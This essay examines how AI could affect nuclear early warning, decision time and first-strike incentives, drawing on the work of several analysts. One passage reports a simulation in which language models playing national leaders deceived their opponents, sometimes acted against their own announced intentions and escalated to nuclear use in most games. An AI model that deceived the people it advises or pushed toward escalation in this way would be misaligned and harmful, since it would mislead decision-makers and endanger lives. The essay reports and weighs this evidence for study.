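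Someone with a duty to challenge an assessment has a harder job during a missile warning than in a policy debate, because the whole assessment may have to be made in three minutes and an objection without new evidence is easy to overrule. The duty is more useful in the days before an alarm, when officials are forming the view of an opponent's intentions that will determine how they interpret the alarm.

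### Language models in a simulated crisis

AI could also influence that view through language models that summarise intelligence or predict what an opponent will do. Erskine and Miller write that these models do not understand, deliberate or exercise judgement, and that "they always make things up", though the output sometimes matches reality. They fear that fluent text will lead officials to credit the models with human abilities and defer to them even more.

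Results published a month later are hard to reconcile with such a low estimate. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved simultaneously. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and Payne scored them for analysis on a scale that reached 1,000.

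The models reasoned about each other's beliefs, built reputations and deceived their opponents. In games without a deadline, Claude Sonnet 4's predictions missed the opponent's actual move by an average of 85 points, which is too accurate to be luck. An official deciding whether to use a forecast mainly needs to know how often it is right, whether or not the model understood anything.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model ever chose any of the eight options for making a concession. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini 3 Flash chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose severe escalation short of all-out war, but a rule meant to represent accidents, which sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one, changed its choice to all-out war.

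Deadlines made a large difference. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won 75% of its matches. Its opponents had learned to expect restraint. In a 12-turn game, Claude Sonnet 4 was well ahead on turn 11 and predicted nothing worse than a demonstration of nuclear force, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

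That failure is the experiment's most relevant result for early warning, because a forecast based on an opponent's past behaviour is least reliable when the opponent is about to do something new, such as launch a surprise attack. The change in GPT-5.2 also suggests that a government could test an AI adviser in calm conditions and get quite different advice from it when only minutes remain.

The experiment is limited as evidence about nuclear warning because the models played leaders and had no sensor data to interpret. The games also can't measure automation bias, since no human took advice from the models. Payne notes that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding, and that the effect of the deadlines is hard to isolate because they came with particular scenarios. Newer models have since replaced all three. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans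 Might* objects to the premise because governments are unlikely to let a language model decide on a nuclear strike. Payne agrees that "no one proposes" this and is more concerned with AI that assesses escalation or supports communication in a crisis.

Erskine and Miller's argument about deference holds even if they underrate the technology. Users have fewer reasons to doubt a very good system than a poor one, so they come to trust it and stop looking for the rare errors it still makes. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that early disappointments can also lead people to trust a technology too little after it has improved. The aim is calibration, meaning that trust matches actual performance. This is unusually hard to achieve for missile warning because there has never been a large nuclear attack against which to test the software.

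### Whether faster analysis gives leaders more time

Automation bias and lack of time are separate problems, though writers often treat them as one. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper on military autonomy, argues that together they turn human supervision into rubber-stamping. Time pressure probably does make people defer more to machines, but people also defer when they have plenty of time. The British Post Office faced no deadline like a missile's flight time, yet it wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters because it believed a faulty accounting system despite substantial evidence against it. Giving a warning crew more time would not by itself make it more sceptical of automated warnings.

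Faster assessments could still help a president. If AI cut the assessment of a warning from about three minutes to one, the president would have eight minutes to decide instead of six. If an opponent then deployed missiles that arrived three minutes sooner, the president would have five minutes with AI, compared with three without it.

Using AI is therefore not necessarily a mistake, even if faster weapons use up the minutes it saves. The case against it is stronger if faster analysis itself leads people to expect faster decisions. Commanders who know that an assessment takes one minute may plan for a quicker decision, and an adviser who asks for more time may look obstructive. An opponent that expects a quicker response might speed up its own procedures.

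Conventional warfare offers some evidence that this happens. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, the US military reportedly used an AI system called Maven extensively in its 2026 war against Iran. Information that once took hours or days to reach senior commanders arrived in minutes, which helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short period. The military used the time saved mostly to speed up the campaign. But Maven was meant to make attacks faster, since a target may move. In nuclear warning, the attacker sets the deadline, and a president loses nothing by using all the available time.

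Leaders gain time only if software saves more minutes than new weapons take away, which depends partly on the opponent. The government also has to reserve the saved minutes for human judgement, which is within its control. It could, for instance, set a minimum length for the conference calls or forbid staff to present launch options until a second type of sensor has reported. A state whose forces could survive an attack could go further and wait for the first detonations.

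The value of an extra minute also depends on what evidence arrives during it. If AI finishes analysing the satellite data two minutes early, the president hears about the alarm sooner but has no more evidence that it is real, because ground radar can't yet see the missile. The two minutes help if they let the president wait for the radar report and still have time to act. If officials instead treat the software's confidence as a reason not to wait, they will skip the check most likely to expose its mistake.

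## Crisis stability and the incentive to strike first

In the third route Erskine and Miller describe, AI changes which nuclear forces would survive an attack, and so affects even a leader who never consults it. One side may then see an advantage to exploit, while the other may fire its missiles for fear of losing them. Erskine and Miller don't expect AI to expose whole arsenals to a disarming strike in the foreseeable future. They worry that smaller changes could leave leaders unsure how much of their force would survive.

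### A small model of the decision

Suppose a leader in a crisis can either strike now or wait. Striking first costs the country L1, the damage from whatever retaliation the opponent can still manage. Waiting costs L2 if the opponent attacks and nothing if it doesn't. If the leader puts the chance of being attacked at p, the expected cost of waiting is p × L2, so striking first looks better when:

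p > L1 ÷ L2

If striking first would not reduce a state's losses, then L1 (its losses if it strikes first) equals L2 (its losses if it is struck first), and no probability of enemy attack short of certainty justifies striking first. Second-strike forces create crisis stability by keeping L1 high. The figures below are illustrative.

| Situation | L1 | L2 | Striking first looks better when p exceeds |
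|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side can track the other's missiles | 80 | 100 | 0.80 |
| AI helps the leader's side track the opponent's missiles | 40 | 100 | 0.40 |
| The same, but the tracking has only an even chance of working | 60 on average | 100 | 0.60 |
| Both sides can track each other's missiles | 40 | 120 | 0.33 |

In the last row, L2 rises because a country that waited would suffer the attack and lose most of its own forces. This row has the lowest threshold, so the danger does not cancel out when both sides acquire the technology.

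The probability p is fixed in the model, but in practice it depends on what the opponent is thinking. If each leader knows that the other's threshold has fallen, each has more reason to expect an attack. The economist Thomas Schelling called this spiral the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. The model also sets the loss from peace at zero. If waiting meant defeat in a conventional war, with a loss of 20, the threshold in the second row would fall from 0.40 to 0.25.

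Other omissions make the model too pessimistic. Leaders can also disperse their forces or negotiate, and they may refuse to treat 40 as half as bad as 80 when both figures stand for tens of millions of deaths.

### Finding mobile missiles

Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks, which survive by moving and hiding. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (2024), Steve Fetter of the University of Maryland and Jaganath Sankaran of the University of Texas examined how well satellites could find these trucks. Neither lists the project as an affiliation.

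Commercial satellites can already photograph a site several times a day in enough detail to show objects half a metre across. But their cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they have over land only about 30% of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of weather records for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that satellites could have photographed all four at once in only 64 of the year's 8,760 hours.

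Radar works at night and through cloud, and price is no longer the main obstacle to using it. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 radar satellites would cost $33–46 billion to design and build, and could take detailed images of a given area at most 40% of the time. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small radar satellites for $5–10 million each. Each covers roughly a hundredth as much ground as one in the 2007 design, so constant coverage would take hundreds or thousands of them. But a thousand at $10 million each would cost $10 billion before launch and operation, less than a third of the lower 2007 estimate.

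In a March 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed using AI to pick launchers out of images. Winter-Levy considers this a natural task for AI because the United States probably already collects more data than its analysts can examine. Photographs of launchers on parade in Beijing could help train the software.

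An attacker would still have to hit the launcher after finding it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz points out that the launcher will have moved by the time a weapon arrives. A launcher driving at 40 km/h could be anywhere within 20 km after half an hour, roughly the flight time of an intercontinental missile, which gives an area of more than 1,250 square kilometres. Doubling the launcher's speed quadruples that area, which is why Winter-Levy counts faster driving among the cheap countermeasures.

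States can also disguise their launchers. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile launcher that looked like an ordinary articulated truck. Even with the sharpest satellite images, no one could have told it apart from the hundreds of thousands of real trucks on Soviet roads. Fetter and Sankaran add that states might not practise all their countermeasures in peacetime. An attacker could not train its software on countermeasures it had never seen, or know beforehand whether the software would work against them.

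Using satellites to detect preparations to disperse mobile missiles, bombers and submarines is less demanding but may be more dangerous. These forces are easiest to destroy before they leave their bases. An attacker who thought war was imminent and detected the preparations might strike before the forces left, so a precaution meant to protect them could provoke an attack.

Cheap satellites also help the defender. An enemy could disable a few large warning or communications satellites, but would struggle to destroy thousands of small ones faster than their owner could replace them. A leader who expects warnings and orders to get through has less reason to fire early.

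### Detecting submarines

Submarines can keep L1 high even if an attacker destroys every missile on land. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers rely mainly on low-frequency sound, and modern submarines make very little noise. They can still be detected in principle. Winter-Levy notes that the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines at times from the 1960s to the 1980s. The Soviet boats were noisier than American ones and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic.

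The projected threat to submarines is AI that combines faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors, satellites and underwater drones. The most plausible first step is placing sensors in narrow passages, and Horowitz notes that British and Chinese submarines have to travel through known ones. Following a submarine across an ocean is much harder, because small underwater drones have limited power and cannot easily send data from the deep.

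Fetter and Sankaran are sceptical of claims that radar satellites will find submarines by their wakes. A shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres raises no waves that a satellite could detect.

An attacker also has to find every submarine at the same time. Suppose a country has ten at sea and AI gives an attacker a 95% chance of locating each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that at least one escapes. Winter-Levy says a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. A country like Britain, which has only a few submarines and no other nuclear forces, would be less protected.

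Winter-Levy cites a recent paper in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least 20 years. But Winter-Levy accepts that AI might invent detection methods nobody can foresee, a possibility that the known limits of today's sensors can't rule out.

### Cyber attack before launch

An attacker could also try to prevent retaliation by disabling the networks that carry the launch order. Planners call this a "left of launch" attack, because it comes before the launch on a timeline. Winter-Levy considers cyber operations the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command, and the hardest to assess.

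Ariel Levite worked on this problem before the current generation of AI. He co-wrote *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Levite, Lyu and colleagues, 2021), which came out of a three-year study by the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. Carnegie, not the Harvard project, published the study. Levite was a non-resident senior fellow at Carnegie and a former Israeli atomic energy official.

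The study warned that cyber attacks on nuclear systems could trigger a conflict and that both countries underestimated the risk, according to the South China Morning Post. It also found that they had no effective mechanism for stopping such an attack from escalating. That month, Perkovich and Levite (2021) argued in *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War* that each side would be tempted to use cyber tools early in a crisis to get warning and gain an edge. They thought either government could reduce the danger without waiting for an agreement.

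The temptation is dangerous because spying and sabotage can start with the same intrusion. An agency that breaks into a command network to read messages may also gain the means to block them. If the other side finds the intrusion, it can't be sure whether spying or sabotage was intended, and its estimate of p rises. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2018), James Acton described a related risk in systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. In a conventional war, the United States might attack a Russian early-warning radar to protect American satellites, and Moscow could mistake this for the start of an attack on Russia's nuclear forces.

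Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that the Pentagon is already bringing AI into the cybersecurity of its nuclear command systems, although nuclear operations are not among its main priorities for AI. An AI-assisted attack that silenced a major power's nuclear command is still hypothetical. Winter-Levy notes that an attacker who rehearsed on the real network would risk discovery, and that a model of the network would be only as good as the attacker's knowledge of it. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions for use if the country has been destroyed.

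A state that reveals its access to an enemy's network will probably lose that access, so it has a reason to keep it secret. The enemy then keeps bargaining as if its missiles would work. The Nautilus Institute lists this incentive to misrepresent the balance of power among the underappreciated risks of such cyber operations, but also stresses how hard they are to carry out. Specialists disagree about whether leaders who suspect a vulnerability but can't confirm it would use their weapons early or show restraint. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* treats the question as unresolved.

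### Conventional strikes on nuclear forces

Benjamin Zala thinks AI's effect on first-strike incentives can be understood only alongside the growth of "strategic non-nuclear" weapons, such as precise conventional missiles, missile defences and anti-satellite weapons. He made this argument in a 2023 ANU talk, *Should AI Stay or Should AI Go?*, and in a 2024 article for a collection that Miller edited with Erskine. Miller is the article's link to the project.

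Zala wants to separate risks that writers often lump together under AI, such as the loss of human oversight and reliance on machine analysis. According to a summary in Zatsepina's *Waltzing into uncertainty* (2026), he also thinks using AI to plan how to evade an attack can be stabilising. In the model, better evasion raises the opponent's L1. If the opponent's tracking had cut L1 from 80 to 40 and better evasion brought it back to 70, the threshold would rise from 0.40 to 0.70.

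Conventional weapons matter to crisis stability because a leader might be more willing to attack nuclear forces with them than with nuclear weapons. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) argue in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* that new technologies may create incentives for pre-emption by achieving effects that once required nuclear weapons. Ukraine showed that this is already partly possible when it smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked airfields that housed long-range bombers. The AI-assisted US campaign against Iran is weaker evidence, because Iran had no nuclear arsenal to hide. Drones that could follow mobile missiles across Russia or China in real time remain a projection.

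Horowitz describes a less direct danger. If AI speeds up conventional war, a government may fear that it will lose before it can make a considered nuclear decision. It might then adopt launch on warning or authorize commanders in advance to fire. He also notes that nuclear plans already allow for rapid conventional defeat, which is a reason to doubt this argument.

Missile defence would also lower L1 by stopping some of the missiles that survived a first strike. AI could help distinguish warheads from decoys, but an opponent can hide its best decoys or stage misleading tests to corrupt the training data. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

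### What the writers disagree about

Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect AI to create uncertainty rather than make a disarming strike reliable. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system to locate all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. Doubt on that point discourages an attack, but a defending leader's doubt that the missiles are still hidden encourages early use. Erskine and Miller call this second effect "destabilizing uncertainty", a phrase they borrow from Winter-Levy and Lalwani. The two pairs largely agree about the technology but emphasize different effects. Judging which effect is stronger requires an assumption about how leaders behave when they are unsure.

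Analysts disagree about whether defenders will have time to respond. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could undermine mutual deterrence. Winter-Levy and Lalwani place more weight on countermeasures, many of which are cheap, though Lalwani accepts that a very rapid advance in AI could change this assessment. Tests of tracking software against realistic decoys would help settle the dispute, but governments would keep the results secret. The answer may also differ between forces, because installing netting over a road takes much less time than building a quieter submarine.

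Lin's argument is compatible with either side. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, he holds that nobody can judge the risk of AI apart from a country's whole nuclear posture, meaning its forces, command arrangements, doctrine and priorities. The same warning software can be more dangerous in a country with silo missiles, which create pressure to launch early, than in one without them. Lin also thinks a treaty against AI that assists a first strike would be impossible to verify, because satellite images can be used to count silos but can't show what a computer is doing. If he is right, it is more practical for a state to change its own forces than to seek mutual limits on software.

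Horowitz considers the possibility that the risks of AI will make leaders more careful about where they use it, but he mainly argues that their choices will depend on how confident they are in their second-strike forces. Secure states can leave unreliable AI out of their nuclear systems, while states that feel vulnerable, perhaps North Korea or Pakistan, may be more tempted to automate. American progress in tracking missiles could therefore push a weaker opponent to automate more of its launch process, even if the United States never planned a first strike. Horowitz acknowledges that there isn't yet enough evidence to test such predictions. He is optimistic that leaders will be cautious because he assumes that militaries want weapons that work and leaders want to keep control of them.

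Zatsepina doubts that leaders will be as rational and cautious as deterrence theory assumes once AI shapes their decisions. Her main concern is that states mean different things by deterrence. Russian doctrine treats it as a continuous activity, in peace and war, that combines military and non-military pressure. Suppose Russia holds a nuclear exercise to warn NATO to stay out of a conflict, and Western software classifies it as preparation for an attack. A Western leader's estimate of p then rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Waiting still looks better than striking first if the threshold is 0.80, but not if tracking technology has already lowered it to 0.40.

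Zatsepina's concern doesn't depend on leaders becoming irrational, since the leader in this example reasons correctly from a bad estimate. Her evidence comes from Russian doctrine, official statements and scholarship, and she makes no claim about what AI Russia has installed. How Russian officials understand deterrence is a question of fact, but any claim that software would magnify the difference or help analysts notice it is still an assumption. The effect would depend partly on who trains the software and on what data.
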